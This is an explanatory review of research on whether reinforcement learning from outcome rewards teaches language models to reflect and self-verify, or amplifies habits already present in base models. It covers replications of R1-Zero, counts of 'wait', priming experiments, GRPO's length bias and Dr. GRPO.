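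Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a set of models built on Qwen2.5 and trained by reinforcement learning alone. For each model, they identified 5 to 15 types of reasoning step. They then found a steering vector for each type, a pattern they could add to the base model's internal activity to make it take that kind of step. The base model wrote the solution while the trained model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's internal activity determined which vector to apply.

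Steering the base model on about 5–12% of tokens closed roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models. With the largest model, steering raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model. On harder problems from MATH, it closed about 60% of the gap. Control tests on two model pairs showed that it mattered both when the model was steered and which type of step it was steered towards. The full method closed about 77% of the gap in these pairs, while choosing the type of step at random closed 20–28%. Steering at random positions closed 28% in the larger model and made the smaller one less accurate than it was without steering.

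One weakness is that the vectors could carry some skill that the base model lacked, since the researchers tuned them to make its next token match the trained model's. But the same procedure closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned from R1's worked examples. If the vectors could easily supply missing skills, the procedure should have worked there too. This is the best support for the reply, but it also limits what the reply can claim, because these models mostly learned from the reward when to do things that their base models could already do.

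Other results suggest that the timing is far from perfect. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports that "Oops Moments", in which a model reaches a correct result, reflects on it and changes it to a wrong one, were common during zero-RL training of a 32-billion-parameter model. Training doesn't always make reflection more frequent either. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), words such as "recheck" became more common when a small model trained on a single problem, but slightly less common when it trained on about 1,200.

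It's also hard to say how badly reflection was timed before training. Sea AI Lab found that most reflective phrases from one small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, appeared in wrong answers, and described much of its reflection as superficial. But with the same template, that model solved only about a third of MATH problems in Liu and colleagues' later tests, so most of its phrases of any kind would have appeared in wrong answers.

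A direct test would compare how often each model reconsiders after a mistake and after a correct step. Researchers could give V3-Base and R1-Zero the same partial solutions, half of them with planted errors, without adding "Wait," to prompt reconsideration. Suppose V3-Base reconsidered after 2% of the errors and 0.5% of the correct steps, and R1-Zero after 40% and 10%. Both would be four times as likely to reconsider after an error, so training would have made an existing behaviour more frequent without making it more selective. If V3-Base reconsidered equally often after errors and correct steps, and R1-Zero did so mainly after errors, training would have taught R1-Zero when to reconsider. DeepSeek has released both models, so the test wouldn't require another training run.

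Developers would have to change the pretraining text to find out whether the reward can produce reflection without earlier examples. Microsoft AI (2026) partly did this with MAI-Thinking-1, which began reinforcement learning with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". That counts against the idea that a base model must first see another model's chains of thought. But Microsoft emphasised science, mathematics and code late in pretraining, and such text probably includes people catching their own mistakes. A stricter experiment would also remove those passages from one model's pretraining text, keep them in another's, and apply the same outcome reward to both.

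## What happens when the same training starts from other models?

Researchers have repeated R1-Zero's kind of training on many other base models. Accuracy nearly always rose, but the models often didn't reflect more. Some started to check their work much more often, others had checked it from the start and changed little, and very few picked up the word "wait". What a model had learned before reinforcement learning explains much of this variation. This suggests that outcome reward amplifies existing behaviours rather than discovering new ones, although a few runs fit the pattern badly.

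### The first replications

The best-known early replications all used Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of base models. TinyZero, which appeared within days of R1-Zero, trained small models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and reported that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to search for solutions and verify them. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and reported R1-Zero's pattern of rising accuracy, longer responses and more reflective phrases. DAPO trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with a modified version of GRPO, and presented a response containing "wait a moment" as a sign that reflection had emerged.

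*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) retested both 32-billion-parameter models. Open-Reasoner-Zero solved 91.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, but wrote "wait" only 4 times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored 10.8% with the same prompt and never wrote the word. (The prompt partly explains the low score, since the base model reached 35.8% with a different one.) DAPO's model used "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens, so Kou and colleagues consider its "wait a moment" an isolated case. Both runs reproduced R1-Zero's gain in accuracy, but their models rarely wrote "wait", the word R1-Zero is known for.

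### Ten base models under one recipe

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They applied GRPO with the same settings to ten base models: six from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Mistral, one from Meta's Llama family, and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Each run used about 8,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. Responses grew longer in nine of the ten runs.

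Longer responses can be mere repetition, so the researchers also tracked four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and enumeration (working through possible cases). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which of a model's responses to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, contained each behaviour. They preferred this to counting keywords, which they had found correlate only weakly with reflection and verification.

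| Base model | Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Change in the judged behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | subgoals up 4- to 5-fold, some growth in verification |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | verification and enumeration up 3- to 4-fold |
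| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | verification and enumeration up 3- to 4-fold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | verification and backtracking up from near 0% to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | rare throughout |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B each gained about 15 points with almost no change in these behaviours, so a model can improve a lot without reflecting more. Both already verified and backtracked often before this training, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the large amount of synthetic text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. They conclude that most Qwen2.5 models gave longer responses without more self-reflection, but this fits the larger models better than the two smallest, which did verify more after training.

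Longer responses can be a misleading sign of better reasoning. Mistral-7B's responses also grew longer, but when the researchers read them, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

Of these runs, the one with Mistral-Small-24B provides the best evidence for discovery, and the researchers describe the model's reflection as emerging from scratch. In their example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility", and reaches the correct answer. The untrained model doesn't check its solution this way.

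As with DeepSeek's plot of "wait", though, a rate near zero on the chart doesn't rule out a rare habit in the base model. If the base model had verified its answer in only one response out of 200, one pass through the 8,000 problems, with 8 responses to each, would still have produced about 320 responses that included verification. Many of these would have been correct and earned the reward, because the base model already solved 43.6% of MATH-500.

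Kou and colleagues later counted "wait" in the same trained Mistral model. They found 7 matches in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine ones came after the model's final answer. This is consistent with the GPT-4o result, because a model can substitute a solution back into an equation without writing "wait", as the example shows. But counting "wait" would have missed what may be the largest change in reflection in any of the ten runs.

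Using a language model as the judge can also introduce errors. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences written by OLMo-3, the successor to the OLMo-2 models that Essential AI tested, before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge's labels gave 26.0% before and 12.9% after, reversing the trend. A second judge's labels gave 1.5% and 12.9%, much closer to the experts' figures. This evidence is limited, because the sample is tiny and neither judge was GPT-4o. A judge's errors would also more easily explain a 3-fold rise than a jump from near 0% to 50%. Still, the smaller changes in the table are less certain than they look.

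Zeng and colleagues also tested a different starting point for the same base model, fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model was more accurate at first, but its accuracy and response length peaked lower than in the run without fine-tuning. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model never reached that run's levels of verification, backtracking and enumeration. With 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined late in training. The worked solutions went straight to the answer, and imitating them seems to have made checking rarer before the reward could reinforce it. This supports DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style solutions can limit what a model learns.

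### Giving Llama the missing habits

Comparing base models can't show that habits of reflection cause the later improvement, because the models differ in many other ways. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, therefore added the habits to a model that lacked them.

The researchers used TinyZero's code and its game, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps, using PPO with 4 responses per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus a small bonus for format.

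Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working back from the target. Before training, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

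To test whether the behaviours were responsible, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several sets of solutions. One set contained all four behaviours, another only backtracking, and three more combined backtracking with one other behaviour. Two control sets had no reasoning. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other's was filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as in the four-behaviour set.

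Llama primed with backtracking improved substantially under reinforcement learning, and its best versions matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama primed with either control set stayed at about 30–35%, close to its unprimed result, so extra length alone didn't help. Priming Qwen with an empty chain of thought hurt its performance, because it stopped producing the behaviours it had shown before.

Llama primed on another set, which contained only solutions with wrong final answers, did as well as Llama primed on correct ones. The useful part of the examples was therefore the habit of trying something, noticing that it failed and trying again, rather than how to solve particular puzzles. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correctness, but the experiment shows only that the examples didn't need correct final answers. A failed Countdown solution can still contain correct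 arithmetic and several correct observations that an attempt missed the target, so the experiment doesn't show that priming would work if those checks were wrong too.

When Llama had learned all four behaviours from the priming examples, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet each of the weakened behaviours persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. The reward therefore seems to have selected among the behaviours Llama had already learned, and whether a behaviour persisted depended on which others were present.

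The researchers also tried to produce the behaviours through pretraining text. They found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even in two collections of mathematical web pages. From one of these, they built a set of passages rich in the four behaviours and a control set with few of them, each with 8.3 million tokens. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but only a little after the control set. However, Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets in a question-and-answer format, and for the first set the researchers told it to include the behaviours. The experiment therefore shows that text containing these behaviours prepares a model for reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of unedited web pages.

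Gandhi and colleagues regard the initial behaviours as necessary for efficient improvement. The priming results are good evidence for this in these models on this game. But the training lasted only 250 steps, apparently with 256 questions per step and 4 responses to each. That is about 256,000 responses, a twentieth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and a longer run would have had more chances to reinforce a rare habit. Zeng and colleagues also saw verification grow several-fold in a larger Llama model that was trained on ordinary mathematics problems and never primed. Llama's poor result on Countdown therefore shows only that training can fail to reinforce a rare habit.

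Qwen's behaviour late in training raises another problem for studies that count words. Earlier, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. A reader looking for reflective phrases would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped searching.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait", rather than the behaviour, through the training histories of 120 released or final models. They sampled responses to MATH-500 and counted how often the word appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treated it as near absent below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, or one in 20,000.

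They found 18 usable zero-RL runs from base models below that threshold. To count, a released model had to reach at least half of its published accuracy in their tests, with fewer than 20% of its responses cut off by the length limit. In 17 of the 18 runs, "wait" remained nearly absent after training, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it. Across all 18, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points.

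Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from base models that didn't use "wait", 13 began using it. The remaining one, from Nvidia, used "but" and "perhaps" very heavily instead. Among models built on Qwen2.5-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO hardly ever write "wait", while a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

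| Starting model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero-RL (Zeng and colleagues) | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on R1's responses | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
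| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL (released recipe) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a planted "wait", GRPO | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The one exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was more than a hundred times higher, and most uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." With the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B ended just below the threshold, at 0.04. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their own recipe, the rate rose to 0.08 at both 100 and 200 steps, then fell to 0.03. They suspect the word was latent in this base model, because Alibaba increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in Qwen3's pretraining. It is unclear whether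 that data included reasoning traces.

R1-Zero resembles this exception more than it resembles the other 17 runs, since its use of "wait" also rose sharply from almost nothing. DeepSeek's curve could still be correct, but the 17 runs show that it isn't a normal result of outcome reward, because models trained with the same kind of reward usually don't use the word.

The sample is also strongly biased towards Qwen models, which were the starting point for 17 of the 18 runs. The other run started from Mistral-Small-24B. Two of the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, often verified and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, according to GPT-4o. Base models that lack "wait" don't necessarily lack reflection, so the study is much stronger evidence about where the word came from than about where the behaviour came from. All the reinforcement learning runs it covers used mathematics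 in English and models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and mixed two languages.

### When the word is already there

OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training, so Kou and colleagues could find when the model began using "wait" often. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during ordinary pretraining. The rate jumped to 4.03 with mid-training, a late stage of text prediction on selected data, which for OLMo-3 included reasoning traces. The researchers didn't repeat the stage without the traces, so the evidence that the traces caused the increase is circumstantial, but a hundredfold jump at that point is hard to explain otherwise.

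The rate then rose from about 5 to a peak of 17 under the released zero-RL recipe and ended at about 12. The word's use also changed. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, including in the question "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times in a slightly longer solution, sometimes only to restate a correct value, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

Outcome reward doesn't always make "wait" more frequent, even when training starts from the same model. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from a reference model. The word's rate ended at 0.81 times its starting level, compared with 1.58 times for the released recipe at the same step. The recipes differ in several ways, so this experiment doesn't show which difference matters. But both rewarded correct answers, so something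 other than that reward must help determine whether "wait" becomes more frequent.

They also introduced the word to a model that lacked it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and the word didn't appear once in 3 million tokens, although they had predicted that reinforcement learning would amplify it.

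Response length might have explained the loss of "wait". Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so training favoured shorter responses. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished. "Wait" still fell to 0.03% of its starting rate. When they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead, it fell to 12% of its starting rate. This suggests that some of the loss came from a general removal of planted openers, but training removed "wait" much more thoroughly.

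This looks like the opposite of what happened to Llama, where planted backtracking and verification grew. I would expect both results if training reinforces habits that help and removes those that don't. Llama's examples taught it to abandon failed attempts, which helps in Countdown. In the other experiment, "Wait," probably marked no real change of direction, since the researchers could replace it with "Next," in their planted solutions without changing the rest of the text. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different algorithms and tasks.

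### Does training improve the timing?

Kou and colleagues also used planted errors to test whether training improved the timing of OLMo-3's reflection. For each problem, they prepared a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. They let the model continue from both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ |
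| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After the released zero-RL recipe | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well a signal separates two situations:

d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. If the word were equally likely in both situations, d′ would be 0. For the trained model, z(0.737) ≈ 0.63 and z(0.254) ≈ −0.66, so d′ ≈ 1.29.

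The base model already timed its use of the word much better than chance, and training improved that timing. The word's rate rose by about 27 points after errors and by less than 6 after correct steps. This is some of the best evidence that outcome reward can teach a model when to reconsider, and it contradicted the researchers' prediction that the word would lose its connection to errors.

The improvement looks smaller when measured by how often "wait" follows an error. Suppose one step in ten is wrong and the test's rates carry over to ordinary responses. In 1,000 steps, the base model would write "wait" after 47 of the 100 wrong steps and 179 of the 900 correct ones, so about 21% of its uses of "wait" would follow an error. The trained model would write it after 74 wrong steps and 229 correct ones, which raises the share to about 24%.

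The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it doesn't record whether the model fixed them. The gain may also be specific to zero-RL runs. For all reflective openers combined, the same measure rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in the zero-RL run. In the version of OLMo-3 that learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, it rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion.

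### A trillion parameters

None of these replications came close to R1-Zero's size. In July 2026, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger run than DeepSeek's. The team, mostly from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, started from a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. They used the same kinds of reward and the same number of responses per question as in R1-Zero's training. After only the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

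Tang and colleagues report that self-verification emerged spontaneously, along with numbered steps, alternative approaches and remarks such as "brain fart". In their example of verification, the model calculates the volume of liquid 2 feet deep in a cylindrical tank lying on its side, 20 feet long and 8 feet across. It gets 320π/3 − 80√3 cubic feet, compares this with a general formula, and then reviews its integration for mistakes. The answer is correct, and these are real checks. However, the model introduces the formula with "Looking up similar problems", when it could only have been recalling it.

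This evidence for discovery has the same gap as DeepSeek's "aha moment". The paper supports its claim with selected examples. It gives no count of how often the trained model verified its work and no comparison with the base model. Some of its explanations also point to pretraining. The researchers think the informal remarks came from internet forums, and write that reinforcement learning can't invent techniques missing from the pretraining data.

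Their training also involved more than rewarding answers. In the first stage, they chose a version of the algorithm that encourages longer responses. They then selected the model's shortest correct responses, had the model remove parts it labelled redundant, and fine-tuned the base model on the result before further reinforcement learning. That editing may have partly shaped the final model's style.

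The comparison with their smaller model is more informative. They needed a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and self-verification at 104 billion parameters, but not at a trillion. They take this as evidence that scale lets a model discover such strategies by itself. But a larger base model might verify its work more often before reinforcement learning, which would give the reward more of that behaviour to amplify. Gandhi and colleagues saw this kind of difference in Llama models before reinforcement learning. On Countdown, the 70-billion-parameter model generally showed more of the four behaviours than the 3-billion one, although it still rarely backtracked.

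## Why did the responses grow longer, and did the extra text help?

Longer attempts at hard problems probably earned the reward more often, which would be enough to make R1-Zero's responses grow. The training algorithm may also have contributed by penalising long wrong answers too lightly, though it isn't clear that DeepSeek used the version of the formula that does this. Some of the extra text was reflection. In other reasoning models, reflection mostly confirms answers the model has already reached and corrects a few. The one study here that tested R1-Zero found no consistent benefit from it.

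### Longer attempts at hard problems

Hard problems take more steps, and reasoning models write more when they work on them. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged 5,755 tokens per response on MATH-500 and 22,998 on the harder AIME 2025. But as far as DeepSeek reported, the training questions didn't get harder during the run, so difficulty alone can't explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Something must have favoured longer responses to similar questions.

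Outcome reward can lengthen responses in the same way that it can favour re-checks. Suppose a problem takes about 3,000 tokens to work through, and the model usually guesses an answer after 1,000. The occasional long attempts will supply most of the correct answers, so training will make long attempts more likely. The effect could strengthen over time, because questions the model always solves stop contributing to the updates and harder ones contribute a larger share.

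To confirm that the extra text helped, DeepSeek would need to compare responses to the same question and show that the longer ones were right more often. It had the data but didn't publish the comparison. Comparing responses across questions would be misleading, because hard questions lead to both longer responses and more mistakes.

### How averaging over tokens favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in the GRPO formula. The original version averages over the tokens in each response instead of adding them up. Leaving out the clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the update from response i is

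(Aᵢ / Lᵢ) × (sum of gₜ over all Lᵢ tokens)

Aᵢ is the response's advantage, Lᵢ is its length in tokens, and gₜ is the parameter change that would make token t more likely. Each token in response i therefore gets a weight of Aᵢ / Lᵢ. When 4 of 16 responses are correct, the advantage is +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each incorrect one, and the weights are as follows.

| Response | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens | Weight per token at 10,000 tokens |
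| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +0.00173 | +0.000173 |
| Wrong | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

Each token in the long wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in the short one. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short wrong ones, and encourages short correct responses more than long correct ones.

An update designed to raise the average reward wouldn't include this division. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update should multiply that sum by the advantage. Dividing by length makes the size of the update depend on something unrelated to whether the answer was right.

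The division should mainly lengthen failed responses, though, rather than all responses. Suppose length has no connection with correctness, and half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones run to 10,000 tokens. The two long correct responses push upwards with 2 × 1.73 and the six long wrong ones push downwards with 6 × 0.58. These cancel, and they still cancel after dividing both by 10,000. The bias matters when some feature of an attempt, such as a messy equation halfway through, makes failure more likely. Training then favours longer text in those attempts and shorter text in the ones that are going well.

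### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each response's length. It also computes the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The second change, removing the division by the standard deviation, reduces the relative influence of questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With the original formula, a question that the model gets right once in 16 tries has about 48% of the influence of one that it gets right 8 times. Without the division, this falls to 23%.

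To compare the algorithms, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At first, reward and response length rose together under both. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, while overall accuracy was similar. These results match the formula's prediction and show that some of the growth in this small model did not improve accuracy. However, the length bias can't have caused the early growth under Dr. GRPO.

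The researchers saw a similar difference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had further pretrained on mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length both rose, a pattern that could easily be mistaken for a smaller version of R1-Zero's curve. Under Dr. GRPO, its responses stayed shorter.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% on the five benchmarks with responses of at most 3,000 tokens. SimpleRL-Zero-7B, an earlier zero-RL model of the same size, averaged 46.6%. The two recipes differ in other ways, but the result shows that a model can do well on these benchmarks without very long responses.

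Replications that used PPO have the same problem. Liu and colleagues found the division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

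### Did R1-Zero's run have this bias?

The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each complete response's probability under the new and old versions of the model, without dividing by response length. Taken literally, this gives a plain sum over tokens, so long wrong responses get their full penalty.

But the printed formula may be shorthand. DeepSeek cites the original GRPO paper as the source of its algorithm, and that paper's formula averages over tokens. In describing R1's training, DeepSeek also warns that a low clipping threshold can cut off gradients "for a significant number of tokens". That suggests its code clipped token by token, whereas the printed formula clips whole responses. Code that works token by token could either sum or average over tokens, so the published description doesn't show which the run used, though the training code would.

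Liu and colleagues' tests of the finished model offer some indirect evidence. They gave the same 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero and measured the average response length, apparently in characters.

| Type of response | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0-fold |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9-fold |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9-fold |

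R1-Zero's wrong responses are much longer than its correct ones, but the ratio was almost the same in the base model. If the length bias had driven most of the growth, wrong responses should have grown by a larger factor than correct ones.

A change in the mix of questions can explain only a small part of the eightfold increase in the length of correct responses. Training turned most of the wrong answers into right ones, so R1-Zero's correct group includes harder questions than the base model's did. But the base model's wrong responses were only 1.7 times as long as its correct ones.

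This evidence counts against the length bias as the main cause, but not decisively. Liu and colleagues excluded responses that hit the length limit, which may have included many of the longest failures. A tendency to write at length could also spread from failing attempts to successful ones, since the model often can't predict at the start whether an attempt will succeed. The increased length of correct responses shows only that long correct responses had become normal, not that they needed the extra text.

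### PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model

DeepSeek suggests that its choice of GRPO over PPO also mattered. Both algorithms penalise a model for moving too far from a reference copy, but they apply the penalty differently. PPO normally subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total for a response is

reward for the answer − β × (sum over tokens of log(p / p_ref))

Here p is the probability the model gives a token, p_ref is the probability the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is summed over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. Suppose β is 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the logarithm of p/p_ref averages 0.05 per token. A correct response of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.05 of its reward of 1, and a correct response of 10,000 tokens loses half of it. PPO could therefore discourage long responses even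 when they are correct.

GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training objective rather than to the reward. The original formula averages the penalty over tokens, so a long response gets no larger a penalty than a short one that departs from the reference model by the same amount per token. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which stopped the penalty from building up.

The argument is sound, but it explains only why PPO might prevent growth, and something else still has to make longer responses more likely under GRPO. The 0.05 above is only an illustration, since the size of the effect depends on how far the model moves from the reference. Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses also grew under PPO, but its developers left out the penalty, so that run doesn't test the argument.

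### Reflection and accuracy in R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They chose MATH questions for which at least one of eight responses contained reflection, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

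This is weaker evidence against reflection than it may seem. R1-Zero gets most MATH questions right, so on many of them both groups may have scored close to 100%, and a tie would count as "no more accurate". The comparisons are also noisy. If 20 of the 100 responses contain reflection and about half of all the responses are correct, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 12 percentage points. The result is compatible with no average effect or a modest benefit, but it does rule out the idea that reflection reliably improves R1-Zero's answers.

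Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions prompt more reflection and also produce more wrong answers. But the model may still reconsider mostly in attempts that are already going badly.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 responses to a question contain no serious mistake and no reconsideration, and 76 of them reach the right answer. The other 20 contain a serious mistake. The model reconsiders in 10 of these and gets 4 right, and it carries on in the other 10 and gets 1 right. Reconsidering has quadrupled the chance of recovering from a mistake. Yet only 40% of responses with reconsideration are right, compared with 86% of the rest (77 out of 90), so a simple comparison would make reconsidering look very harmful.

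### Changes of approach in other models

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* contains what looks like the strongest evidence against the usefulness of mid-response reversals. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model with GRPO and also tested R1, but not R1-Zero. GPT-4o judged whether each response changed approach, which required both a phrase such as "wait" and a real revision of the plan.

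| Model on MATH-500 | Responses that change approach | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without | Difference in points | Difference after adjusting for the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| R1 | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% | −33.9 | not reported |

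The last column comes from a regression that controls for the problem being attempted. Controlling for this removes more than half of the difference for all three trained models, and nearly four fifths for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the apparent harm therefore arose because the models changed approach more often on hard problems. The rest could be real harm, or it could arise because the models changed approach more often when an attempt was already failing, as in the example above.

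The experiment's mathematics prompt also stated a hard cap of 750 tokens, and the researchers applied the same limit during training. A model that abandoned an approach after 500 tokens therefore had little room to complete another. R1 scored only about 54% under these conditions, on a benchmark where Kang and colleagues say the best models exceed 95%. (The rate for R1 is also uncertain, because it is given as no more than 0.25% in the paper's text and about 5% in its tables.) These results are weak evidence about R1-Zero, which could write tens of thousands of tokens.

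The same researchers ran a better test of cause and effect by collecting a model's first response, then querying it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Across Qwen2.5-1.5B's training checkpoints, the second query raised accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, fixing 50,574 wrong answers and spoiling 23,500 right ones. Gains were larger on responses where the model's next-token predictions had been less certain. Accuracy rose 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B but fell 4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

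Reconsidering can therefore help some models. But instructing a model to reconsider every time is different from the model learning to do so at certain moments, and the extra attempt may have helped partly by letting the model write more reasoning.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues looked at how the answer changed within each response, which avoided the problem of comparing different responses. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1 but not R1-Zero. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a possible final answer, counted everything after the first such answer as reflection, and checked whether later answers differed.

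More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most of the models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is roughly the opposite of what would be most useful.

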